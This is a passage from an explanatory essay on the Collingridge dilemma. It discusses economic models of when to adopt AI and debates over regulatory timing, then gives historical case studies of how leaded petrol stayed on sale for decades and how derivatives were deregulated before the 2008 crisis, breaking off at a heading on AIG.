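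Larger harms make good information much more valuable, but also make enough of it harder to get. If the damage is 8,000 instead of 80, adopting the technology now has an expected result of −1,580, while waiting for certain knowledge still has an expected result of 8. But if the research misses just one harmful technology in a hundred, society should not adopt even after a favourable result, because the expected harm from the remaining risk is 16 and the expected benefit is only about 8.

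### A model that favours slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to a whole economy over many years. In the model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, since the model assumes that a more capable technology does more harm in the wrong hands. Each year without a disaster makes people somewhat more confident that none is coming.

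A sector should switch once

annual gain from switching > μ × λ × η × C.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the kind that leads to a disaster, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is. The chance that the sector can't switch back is η, and C is the cost of being stuck from then on, including lost output as well as damage.

In the main numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average (λ = 0.05), and half of the sectors can't switch back (η = 0.5). A sector that switches at the start therefore has about a 0.5% chance each year of being hit by a disaster and unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. It is best to adopt slowly at first and speed up later, as disaster comes to seem less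 likely. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. When the potential damage is severe, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The first is that its potential damage grows faster too. The second is that when a technology promises very large gains far into the future, a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison, while a disaster could destroy a great deal. When the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption.

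Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, a social media company could profit from using AI to spread disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy. A tax on using the technology could correct this if regulators set each sector's rate based on the harm that firms there ignore. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a record of safety elsewhere.

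The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. The 20% comes from doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser harms, and the paper acknowledges huge uncertainty about all the important numbers. The model also deals with misuse that people could partly contain afterwards. The paper warns that treating damage as lost output may not work for existential risk.

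### A model that favours learning through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and models the case without it. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so society learns nothing about harms if nobody uses it.

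This can make it sensible to adopt a technology that people expect to do more harm than good. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 per period, with a 30% chance of damage of 40 per period. Full adoption in the first period brings an expected loss of 2, but it also reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. If society can then withdraw it if it is harmful, the second period brings an expected gain of 7, which outweighs the first period's loss.

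If adoption is permanent, Gans's advice depends on people's initial beliefs. Those who expected the technology to be beneficial should adopt somewhat less at first, because learning will allow them to expand later, while those who expected it to be harmful may have reason to adopt a little instead of none.

His assumption makes small trials nearly useless. In the earlier example with damage of 80 and permanent adoption, a trial in a tenth of the economy would have only a 10% chance of revealing a harm, and would be worth 0.4. The best choice would be to adopt in about 86% of the economy at once, which would be worth 4.3. If the small trial were certain to reveal the harm, it would be worth 7.6, almost as much as learning by waiting.

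In *The right way to regulate AI*, a newspaper commentary in the Oman Observer, Gans recommends making AI adoption more reversible and running more small-scale experiments to find harms while they can still be limited. This is close to Collingridge's remedy. But it is good advice only if the experiments reveal more than their size would suggest, which Gans's model doesn't allow.

Whether lab learning is realistic depends on the harm. Gans thinks it works well for drugs and building materials, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but have wider effects once millions use it. Lab tests can also make a useful technology look harmful. Generative AI might discourage students at first by making assessment harder, but later give them personal tutors, and a regulator who saw only the early effect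 might block it.

Gans mostly considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he associates catastrophic harm with a more general kind of AI than the one he is discussing. His argument depends on a second period in which people can use what they have learned, so it doesn't apply to a danger whose first clear signal is the catastrophe. The Acemoglu and Lensman model has a related weakness. It isn't clear why the passing years should reassure anyone if the only evidence of safety is that nothing has happened yet, and nobody is using the technology. The arguments for delay and for speed both need a source of information other than the disaster, such as research or the testing of AI models before release.

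### Harms that people foresaw

One objection to Collingridge is that people often foresee the harm and ignore it. Climate change is an example. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and had confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before governments took it up.

The same article argues that a new technology need not bring a new kind of harm, since even disruptive innovations use the same chemical elements. Most of the environmental risks that industrial countries have managed well came from familiar pollutants, fuels or waste. The information problem was more serious when the harm came through an unexpected mechanism. In the 1970s, for example, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons, then thought harmless, could destroy the ozone layer.

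Political pressure can also turn real uncertainty into an excuse. The article cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that this happens in fisheries. They say that nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take, that people who profit from fishing press for the optimistic estimate, and that fleets then overfish even under laws intended to stop them. The European Environment Agency drew twelve "late lessons" from a set of historical cases. The first two, which cover both sides of the dispute, are that governments should acknowledge ignorance when they assess a technology and that they should pay for long-term monitoring and research into early warnings.

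In Collingridge's defence, somebody has warned about almost every technology, and in hindsight people pick out the warnings that came true. He claimed only that people know too little early on to justify control, and how much they need to know depends on how burdensome the control would be and how bad the harm. The objection still limits what his remedy can do. Monitoring will find an error, but if the people in charge have already decided to disregard it, they won't fix it, even if the design is easy to change.

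Collingridge may also have been too pessimistic about entrenched technologies. He regarded nuclear power as an especially strong case of the dilemma, and it did prove large, expensive and slow to change. Yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power's safety record as a success. The worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may cause about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

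The article attributes this to unusually good conditions for control. There are few nuclear plants, skilled organisations run them, engineers can add several layers of protection, and the public dreads an accident, so hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. Safety became entrenched along with the technology. But a few decades without a worse accident can't prove that very rare disasters are under control, and other technologies lack these advantages. The article puts AI among the harder cases, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, because each name covers many different activities. Regulators can easily aim a rule at the wrong activities, and developers can get around it with small changes.

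### Who gets to correct the mistake?

Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but neglect the rest of Collingridge's work. They admire his emphasis on openness and reversibility, but think he said too little about power. He wanted the people affected by a technology to help control it, but did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they could prevail over the companies and governments committed to it.

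Genus and Stirling also see a tension between small steps and problems such as climate change, which seem to require large changes quickly. They point out that small steps can add up to a large change, but this doesn't fully resolve the tension when there is a deadline.

Their own answer is more democracy, with open disagreement among experts and a larger role for citizens. This addresses harms that insiders foresee and ignore, but it could also make government slower. Collingridge wrote that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. A group could use its veto to stop a bad project before it becomes entrenched, or just as easily to stop a rule against that project, so this part of his remedy for the dilemma could make the pacing problem worse.

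### Early rules or late ones?

People cite the dilemma on both sides of the debate over when to regulate AI. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, use it to support the EU's AI Act. They argue that once public bodies have built an AI system into decisions about welfare or credit, the system is very hard to examine or replace, so governments should act before then. They think the Act avoids the information problem by being adaptable. For example, it provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under official supervision and the authorities can stop a test that endangers people.

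Thierer sees the dilemma as a covert argument for controlling technologies before anyone has shown that they are harmful. He objects that people who call for early control rarely say what rules they want, and that their proposals target hypothetical harms. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan similarly warns against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage", as Eguiluz and colleagues report.

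Each side relies on half of the dilemma. It would always be better to regulate early if entrenchment were the only difficulty, and to wait if the only difficulty were lack of information. Because both problems exist, both options have drawbacks, and we can't tell from the dilemma alone which option is worse. That depends on facts about the particular technology, such as whether people can withdraw it, whether they can study its dangers without using it widely, and how much they lose by delay.

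Rules can become entrenched too. Congress took 38 years to narrow the American ban on cancer-causing food additives. So Collingridge's advice applies to regulators as well as engineers. A duty to report accidents, or a licensing scheme that expires after five years unless legislators renew it, is fairly easy to abandon if the danger proves imaginary. Such rules can also produce the evidence regulators would need for a stricter one. But they aren't enough when harm could become permanent before anyone reports an accident. In that case, a temporary ban may be easier to correct than permission, because legislators can lift the ban later.

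## Why did leaded petrol stay on sale for decades?

In May 1925 the American makers of leaded petrol voluntarily stopped selling it while scientists studied whether it was safe. A committee found no good grounds for banning it, and sales resumed in 1926. The United States did not ban leaded petrol from its roads until 1996.

### A known poison

On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped "knock", the uneven burning of fuel that limits an engine's power. The team, led by Thomas Midgley, already knew of other additives that worked, but lead was cheap. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that a penny's worth would treat a gallon, and that Midgley hoped to make about $36 million a year from the additive.

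Scientists already knew that lead was poisonous. The physician Alice Hamilton had found over 500 cases of lead poisoning among Illinois workers. A chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years warned GM that it was "a creeping and malicious poison".

The government also received a warning before sales began in February 1923. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes a letter of October 1922 in which the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One official there suggested experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel should show whether it was dangerous. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, then asked DuPont, the chemical company that part-owned GM, whether anyone had considered the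 public's health. Midgley replied that they had given it serious thought but had no experimental data.

GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust from leaded petrol on animals. The contract barred the bureau from issuing progress reports to the press. By August 1924, it also gave the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the lead additive, the right to approve any paper before publication.

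That October, five of the 49 workers at a tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died within days, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released its preliminary finding that the danger to the public was remote. Hamilton and other critics objected to GM's funding and to keeping the test animals in well-ventilated cages, where lead dust could not build up.

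The men who died had handled the concentrated additive, so their deaths did not show that exhaust from the diluted fuel was dangerous. This let the companies treat the problem as a factory safety issue, which they could fix.

### The 1925 conference

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925 and told the participants that no federal law gave his service authority over tetraethyl lead, even if it turned out to harm the public (Nriagu, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*). He therefore could not have banned leaded petrol even if every participant had agreed that it was harmful.

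Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, asked for a law requiring companies to prove substances like leaded petrol harmless before selling them for general use. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. His prediction is close to the Collingridge dilemma, and he made it 55 years before Collingridge's book.

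Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised Ethyl, took the opposite view. He promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that it was "an actual hazard", but said that nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". Most of the public health officials there also wanted strong evidence of harm before a ban.

Ethyl's representative called the additive an "apparent gift of God", and the companies said they had no alternative to it. Kovarik calls that claim a deception, because GM's laboratory had found several alternatives. Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, did admit at the conference that alcohol and some other fuels prevented knock, but said this would not work for the great bulk of ordinary petrol.

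The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven experts, who examined 252 men in seven months. Of these, 134 were drivers or garage workers who used or handled leaded petrol, 57 did similar work with unleaded petrol, and 61 worked in factories with heavy exposure to lead dust. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use.

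The committee knew its study was limited. The drivers had used leaded petrol for only about two years, and all the subjects were working men, so the study could not have detected harm to children or the effects of a lifetime's exposure. The committee warned that wider use might create very different conditions, and that even the slight build-up of lead in the body that it had observed might eventually cause chronic disease. It urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research.

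That never happened. Kehoe argued that the industry should pay for any further studies, and he carried them out himself. Gans's argument for adopting a technology in order to learn about it depends on somebody looking for the harm. The United States adopted leaded petrol and left that job to the company that sold it.

### Kehoe's standard of proof

The lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, funded most of his research and paid all but one dollar of his yearly salary. Kehoe described the laboratory as the only source of new information on safety standards for lead.

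The industry also had influence in scientific journals. During the 1920s dispute, the American Journal of Public Health printed an unsigned editorial reporting evidence of the fuel's "complete safety". Rosner (2026), writing in The Milbank Quarterly, recalls that its author, Emery Hayhurst, secretly consulted for the makers of leaded petrol. Rosner isn't neutral, as he testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead and other pollutants. But the journal's editors checked their archive in 1985 and found that Hayhurst had been on its editorial committee.

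Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the body, that people normally excrete as much as they take in, and that poisoning begins only above a threshold. He put the threshold for young children at 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams (roughly a decilitre) of blood. He estimated that air containing up to about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre was safe, whereas the US limit since 2008 has been 0.15 micrograms.

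He defined lead poisoning by its clinical symptoms, so a child who lost some intelligence but had no cramps or convulsions would not count as poisoned. Doctors who looked for poisoning at low doses would therefore not find any.

Kehoe was right that a ban needs evidence. Nobody can prove that a substance is completely harmless, so Henderson's rule, taken literally, would have kept almost every new product off the market. But Kehoe's rule put the burden of proof on people with little money for research, while the company that could fund it profited from the product. American refiners were using over 100,000 tons of lead a year by the early 1950s and over 270,000 tons by the early 1970s.

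### Patterson's challenge

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, attacked Kehoe's idea of a normal lead level in 1965. Almost all Americans had absorbed industrial lead, so comparing them with one another could not show how much was natural. Patterson instead used geochemical evidence to estimate how much lead people carried before industry. He concluded that Americans carried up to 100 times that amount and were suffering what a Caltech account quotes him as calling "severe chronic lead insult". He estimated that city air contained about 2,000 times the natural concentration of lead.

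In 1966 Patterson told a Senate hearing that public health agencies had violated their duties by working with the lead industry to decide whether its product was dangerous.

Patterson had shown that people were heavily exposed to lead, but not that the exposure had hurt them. He argued that recognised lead poisoning was only the extreme end of a range of effects, and that lower doses probably did damage that doctors could not detect. Testing this reasonable inference required measuring small amounts of lead in many people. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, the means to do so became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

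### The EPA's rule

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control or prohibit any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the EPA's rule on lead, were both in their first full-time jobs. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they recall that they got the work mainly because nobody else was available.

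The EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, relied on a statistical link between lead in the air and lead in the blood, and the industry attacked the evidence for that link. In January 1973 the EPA proposed a revised rule on the broader grounds that it would reduce people's total exposure to lead, including the lead that children swallowed in dirt and dust near roads. An environmental group then sued to force a decision, and in October the court gave the EPA 30 days to make one. The final rule, issued within weeks, required refiners to reduce lead to an average of half a gram per gallon of petrol over five years. The EPA expected this to cut emissions by 60% to 65% by 1980.

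Bridbord and Hanson describe strong resistance to removing lead from petrol. A lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and an industry delegation told the head of the EPA that lead was an essential nutrient. During the oil shortage of 1973, senior officials told the two men that removing lead was politically impossible. Opponents also warned that the rule could endanger as many as 50 refineries, but only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule.

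### What the court allowed

Ethyl and other companies challenged the rule. In December 1974 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set it aside. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976).

Ethyl argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, answered that "endanger" means something less than harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town that escapes untouched. The EPA could therefore act on a "significant risk" before anyone had proved that leaded petrol had hurt people.

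He added that danger depends on both the probability and severity of a harm, so a less likely harm can still count as a danger if it is more severe. By that reasoning, a 1% chance of poisoning a million children is as serious as a 50% chance of poisoning 20,000.

Ethyl also wanted the EPA to show that lead from petrol was dangerous by itself. The court imagined a person who gets 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from food and another 30 from the air. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but 60 would be. If regulators had to consider each source separately, they could never act on either.

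The court let the EPA draw conclusions from suspected relationships, trends and imperfect data. The agency still had to consider the available evidence and give rational reasons, and it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

Wright wrote that "awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation." He explained that low doses of lead could take a lifetime to cause visible illness, and that scientists could not find an unexposed population for comparison and could not ethically poison people in experiments.

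But the court was interpreting one phrase in one law, and it noted that another section of the same act required an actual "adverse effect" before the EPA could regulate. The decision allowed the EPA to act early but did not require it to. One more dissenting judge would have changed the result.

### How lead left petrol

Health was only one reason lead disappeared from American petrol. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which most new American cars had by 1975 to reduce other pollutants. A separate EPA rule ensured that drivers of these cars could buy unleaded petrol, so leaded petrol would have declined anyway as people scrapped their old cars. Bridbord and Hanson argue that the health rule was still necessary to speed the decline and to prevent a return to lead if someone invented a converter that could tolerate it.

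In 1985 the EPA ordered a much deeper cut, from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.1 grams by January 1986. A ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996, though small aircraft could still use it. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. The UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that Algeria became the last country to stop selling it, in July 2021.

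McGarity's *MTBE* recounts how the main American replacement for lead reduced smog but leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater. The leaks are a reason to test substitutes, but a weak argument for having kept lead.

### How much harm it did

In 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children*, which tested Patterson's suspicion that low doses of lead cause damage. Blood tests mostly show recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so the researchers collected baby teeth from schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns. They compared 58 children with high lead levels to 100 with low levels. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning.

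The high-lead group scored significantly worse on an intelligence test and on measures of attention and speech processing. None of the 39 other variables the team examined could explain the differences. Teachers also rated the behaviour of 2,146 children whose teeth the team had analysed, and reported more problems among those with higher lead levels.

Needleman's study gave much better evidence on low doses than the 1925 study of drivers and garage workers, but it couldn't rule out every other difference between the children or separate the effects of lead in petrol from those of lead in paint. The lead industry later attacked Needleman and accused him of scientific misconduct, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog.

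National blood surveys linked the problem more closely to petrol. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98% between 1976–1980 and 1999–2002. Petrol was probably the main cause, because blood lead has risen and fallen with the use of leaded petrol in many countries, even though the timing differed between them. Reductions in other sources, such as paint, could account for some of the fall.

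The best-known estimate of the total damage comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They used blood tests of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. For 1940 to 1975, when there were no national blood test data, they estimated blood lead from how much leaded petrol Americans used. They applied published estimates of how many IQ points children lose at each level of lead.

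They concluded that lead had cost Americans alive in 2015 about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. Their figures imply that people born from 1966 to 1975 lost about 239 million points, or 29% of the total. All of these people were born after Patterson's paper, and nearly all before the EPA's rule could have had much effect.

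The total includes lead from every source, so *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* is wrong to attribute all of it to leaded petrol, although petrol was the main source for most of the period.

The conversion from blood lead to IQ is also disputed. It comes from an analysis that pooled seven studies and used the blood measurement most strongly associated with IQ. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that this association might partly reflect differences between families. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the team, which had originally included Ernhart, had agreed on this approach before the analysis, and that other studies supported it. Choosing the strongest predictor could still exaggerate the effect somewhat. The exact total is therefore uncertain, but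 the evidence that lead harmed millions of children is strong.

### Two starting points for the response lag

For leaded petrol, both the start and the end of the response lag are open to argument.

| Possible end of the lag | Years from the 1925 conference | Years from Patterson's 1965 paper |
|---|---|---|
| EPA issues its rule, 1973 | 48 | 8 |
| Court upholds the rule, 1976 | 51 | 11 |
| Deep cut takes full effect, 1986 | 61 | 21 |
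| US bans road use, 1996 | 71 | 31 |
| Sales end worldwide, 2021 | 96 | 56 |

For the United States, 1986 is probably the best end date for measuring the lag, which makes it 61 years from 1925 or 21 years from 1965. Blood lead had started to fall quickly in the late 1970s, but 99% of children born between 1976 and 1980 still had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre, above the 3.5 that American health authorities now use to identify children with high exposure.

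The EPA issued its first rule on leaded petrol eight years after Patterson's 1965 paper, about as long as OSHA takes on average to write a workplace standard. The regulation looks slow but fairly ordinary if we count from 1965, and like a failure that lasted most of a lifetime if we count from 1925.

The two verdicts differ because they rest on different standards of evidence for a "credible" warning. By 1925, leading experts had identified the poison, explained how it would reach the public and predicted that the harm would be hard to notice. They had no measurements showing that exhaust had made anyone ill. Patterson had measurements of exposure, but no proof of illness. Someone who insisted on proof of harm at low doses might date the first credible warning to Needleman's study in 1979, six years after the EPA acted.

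The year 1925 is the better starting point for judging whether regulators protect the public in time, because the warnings were already specific enough to justify independent monitoring, and the government's own committee asked for it. Starting in 1965 leaves out the years people spent waiting for proof, but it is more useful for judging how fast institutions moved once they had independent evidence.

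### What caused the delay

About 46 of the 61 years passed before any federal agency had clear power to remove lead from petrol. The EPA then took three years to write its rule, the lawsuits took two more, and the phase-down took about ten. If the EPA had written the rule immediately and nobody had sued, the phase-down would have ended only about five years sooner.

Ignorance explains little of the delay. People knew from the start that lead was poisonous, though not how much damage small doses did. Science in the 1920s might not have been able to measure a loss of a few IQ points, but the committee had already detected lead building up in some of the men it examined, and a public programme could have tracked that buildup as traffic grew. The effects of small doses stayed unknown for so long partly because the government left the research to the industry.

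The burden of proof mattered as much. Under Kehoe's rule, the fuel stayed on sale unless someone proved it was harmful, and the industry controlled most of the research that could have proved it. If Ethyl had been required to show that the risk was small before sales resumed in 1926, a seven-month study of adult men would have been a poor basis for approval.

Entrenchment probably matters more for the later years. In 1925 the fuel had been on sale for only two years, and its makers could withdraw it within weeks. By 1976 about 90% of American petrol contained lead, and millions of drivers had cars designed for it. That was a good reason to phase lead out gradually, but the industry had exaggerated how hard removing it would be. Refiners made the deep cut of 1985 in less than a year.

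## Why were financial derivatives left unregulated until after a crisis?

In 1998 an American financial regulator had authority over part of the derivatives market, unlike the Surgeon General in 1925, who had no legal power to ban leaded petrol. The regulator asked whether the market needed more rules, and within three years Congress had taken away its authority over that part of the market.

### Swaps and credit default swaps

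A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of wheat. In a swap, which is one kind of derivative, two parties exchange streams of payments. *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (Born, 1998) describes a company that has borrowed at a variable interest rate and fears that rates will rise. The company can protect itself by agreeing to pay someone else a fixed rate and receive a variable rate in return.

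Companies can get similar protection on an exchange, where a clearinghouse stands between every buyer and seller and bears the loss if one of them can't pay. When two parties negotiate privately, or "over the counter", each bears the risk that the other can't pay.

A credit default swap resembles insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. Suppose a seller with $100 million sells protection on $2 billion of mortgage securities for 0.2% a year. It earns $4 million a year, and for several years there are no losses. If a tenth of the securities then become worthless, it owes $200 million, twice what it holds. It may run out of money sooner, because these contracts often require the seller to hand over cash as collateral when the securities fall in price. A 10% fall could bring a demand for $200 million before any borrower has defaulted.

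Unlike ordinary insurance, a credit default swap doesn't require the buyer to own the thing insured. If five speculators each buy protection on the same $10 million bond, one default can cost the sellers $50 million.

People usually measure this market by its notional amount, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. This exaggerates the money at risk in most swaps, because two companies that swap interest payments on $100 million never exchange the $100 million. GAO, the congressional audit agency, estimated in 1997 that the contracts' market value was about 3% of the notional amount. But the seller of a credit default swap can end up owing the full notional amount.

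### GAO's warning in 1994

Until the early 1990s, American law required most derivatives to trade on exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps that sophisticated parties negotiated individually (Born 2011, *Deregulation*). Its rules against fraud and manipulation still applied to these swaps.

The next year the head of GAO warned Congress about the market. In his testimony, *Financial Derivatives*, Bowsher (1994) said that 15 major dealers did much of the American business and had extensive contracts with one another. If one suddenly failed, it could endanger the rest, and the government's response "could result in a financial bailout paid for or guaranteed by taxpayers". He added that insurance companies' derivatives affiliates had no federal oversight, although insurers' use of derivatives had doubled in two years. He asked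 Congress to require federal regulation of every major dealer's financial soundness.

Congress did not act. In 1995 the six largest dealers among the securities firms agreed to a voluntary framework, a form of soft law, to estimate their own risks and share the results with regulators. The web page for GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994), the report behind the testimony, lists the main recommendation as closed and not implemented. According to the page, the voluntary effort, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", had replaced the urgency for Congress to act. The proposal, which was meant to prevent a catastrophe, therefore lapsed partly because none had occurred. Yet GAO's follow-up report, *Financial Derivatives* (1996), had found that many of the original concerns remained valid.

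### Born's questions

Brooksley Born became chair of the CFTC in 1996. In May 1998 the agency published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a list of questions about the exemption. The CFTC asked whether dealers should have to register, hold a minimum amount of capital, keep records and report their trades. It also asked whether to relax the exemption's conditions, for example by letting clearinghouses handle swaps, which the 1993 rules did not allow. The CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and that any new restriction would apply only to future contracts.

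It had reasons to ask. The notional amount of the main kinds of swaps had grown by 154% in two and a half years, and less sophisticated users had entered the market. GAO had counted 360 substantial losses by derivatives users. Orange County, California, had gone bankrupt after losing money on derivatives, and the bank Merrill Lynch had agreed to pay it $400 million.

Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chairman Arthur Levitt jointly objected to the questions. They then asked Congress for a moratorium on new CFTC restrictions while the agencies studied the market together. Lindsey (1998) put the SEC's case in *Concerning Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market and Hybrid Instruments*. If swaps were legally futures, as the CFTC implied, any swap outside the exemption might be an illegal contract.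 Lindsey feared that this doubt would destabilise a large global market, and that new costs would stifle innovation or drive business abroad.

The legal worry had some basis, since Born herself told Congress that some swaps outside the exemption might be illegal. But Congress could have confirmed that existing contracts were valid without stopping the CFTC from supervising new ones. Born also said her staff had looked for signs of the predicted disruption and found none. The SEC's argument is also an example of entrenchment, because the market had grown so large that even asking questions about it seemed dangerous.

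In *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, Greenspan (1998) told Congress that the CFTC's governing law existed mainly to stop traders from cornering the grain harvest, and that nobody could corner the supply of dollars or government bonds. He added that professional traders protected themselves by checking one another's finances and insisting on dealing only with firms rated A or higher. He had "no doubt" that losses would mushroom in the next serious downturn, but he saw no reason to question the market's underlying stability.

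Greenspan was probably right about cornering, but GAO had warned of a different danger, that one dealer's failure could bring down others. According to Born, Greenspan also admitted on 7 May 1998 that nobody would fully understand how vulnerable the structure was "until we have it really tested". The market had grown up in prosperous years, so its small losses were a poor guide to how it would behave in bad ones. Born thought this information problem was a reason to gather information, while Greenspan was content to rely on the traders.

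At a hearing in July, Born warned that if Congress passed the moratorium and a crisis followed, her agency's "hands would be tied".

### Long-Term Capital Management and the 2000 Act

The first serious test came two months later, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly defaulted on derivatives with a notional amount of $1.25 trillion, which it had acquired with less than $5 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded that the fund's failure would endanger the financial system, and organised a rescue by 14 of the firms that had traded with it, without using public money.

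A small accident like this is supposed to warn authorities before a large one happens. Born notes that Congress still passed the moratorium a few weeks later. The warning may have been easier to dismiss because private firms had paid for the rescue and the economy had escaped serious harm.

Born left the CFTC in 1999. That year a working group of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC itself recommended changing the law to keep most of these contracts outside the CFTC's authority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* calls it remarkable that all four agencies agreed, given their history of quarrels over jurisdiction. It also says that Born was right, on a plain reading of the old law, that the law covered contracts traded off exchanges. Greenspan (2000), in *Over-the-counter derivatives*, endorsed the recommendations.

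In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which removed the over-the-counter market from the CFTC's jurisdiction and overrode state gambling laws that might otherwise have applied. State insurance supervisors could not regulate credit default swaps either.

The pacing problem is a poor explanation for this outcome. Congress passed the moratorium only about five months after Born raised her questions. The CFTC also had enough time to write an ordinary rule. If it had taken as long as OSHA takes on average to write a workplace standard, a rule begun in May 1998 would have been final in early 2006, more than two years before the worst of the crisis.

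Such a rule might still have failed. Born had asked questions without proposing specific limits, and she did not predict a collapse in mortgage securities. Credit derivatives were a small part of the market in 1998. The CFTC's later support for deregulation suggests that the agency might not have used its power even if Congress had left it in place. But the 2000 Act made it much harder for any regulator to respond as the market changed.

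### The growth of the market

No single data series covers the whole period. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, surveyed derivatives markets in 26 countries in 1995. FX Markets' *BIS Derivatives Survey Defines Volume Of OTC Marketplace* reported the survey's total as about $41 trillion, more than twice most earlier estimates, so even the market's size had been poorly known. The figure for 2000 below is calculated backward from the growth Born reports between the Act and June 2008.

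| Date | Notional amount | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1992 | At least $12.1 trillion | Derivatives, including those on exchanges |
| 1995 | About $41 trillion | Over-the-counter market in 26 countries |
| Mid-1997 | $28.7 trillion | Three kinds of contract, one trade association's members |
| End of 2000 | About $95 trillion | Over-the-counter market |
| June 2008 | $672.6 trillion | Over-the-counter market |

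After the Act, the market doubled about every two years and eight months. Most of it had little to do with mortgages, and the part that nearly brought down the financial system was a tiny share of it. In the 1995 survey, 65% of contracts by notional amount concerned interest rates and 32% foreign exchange.

### AIG

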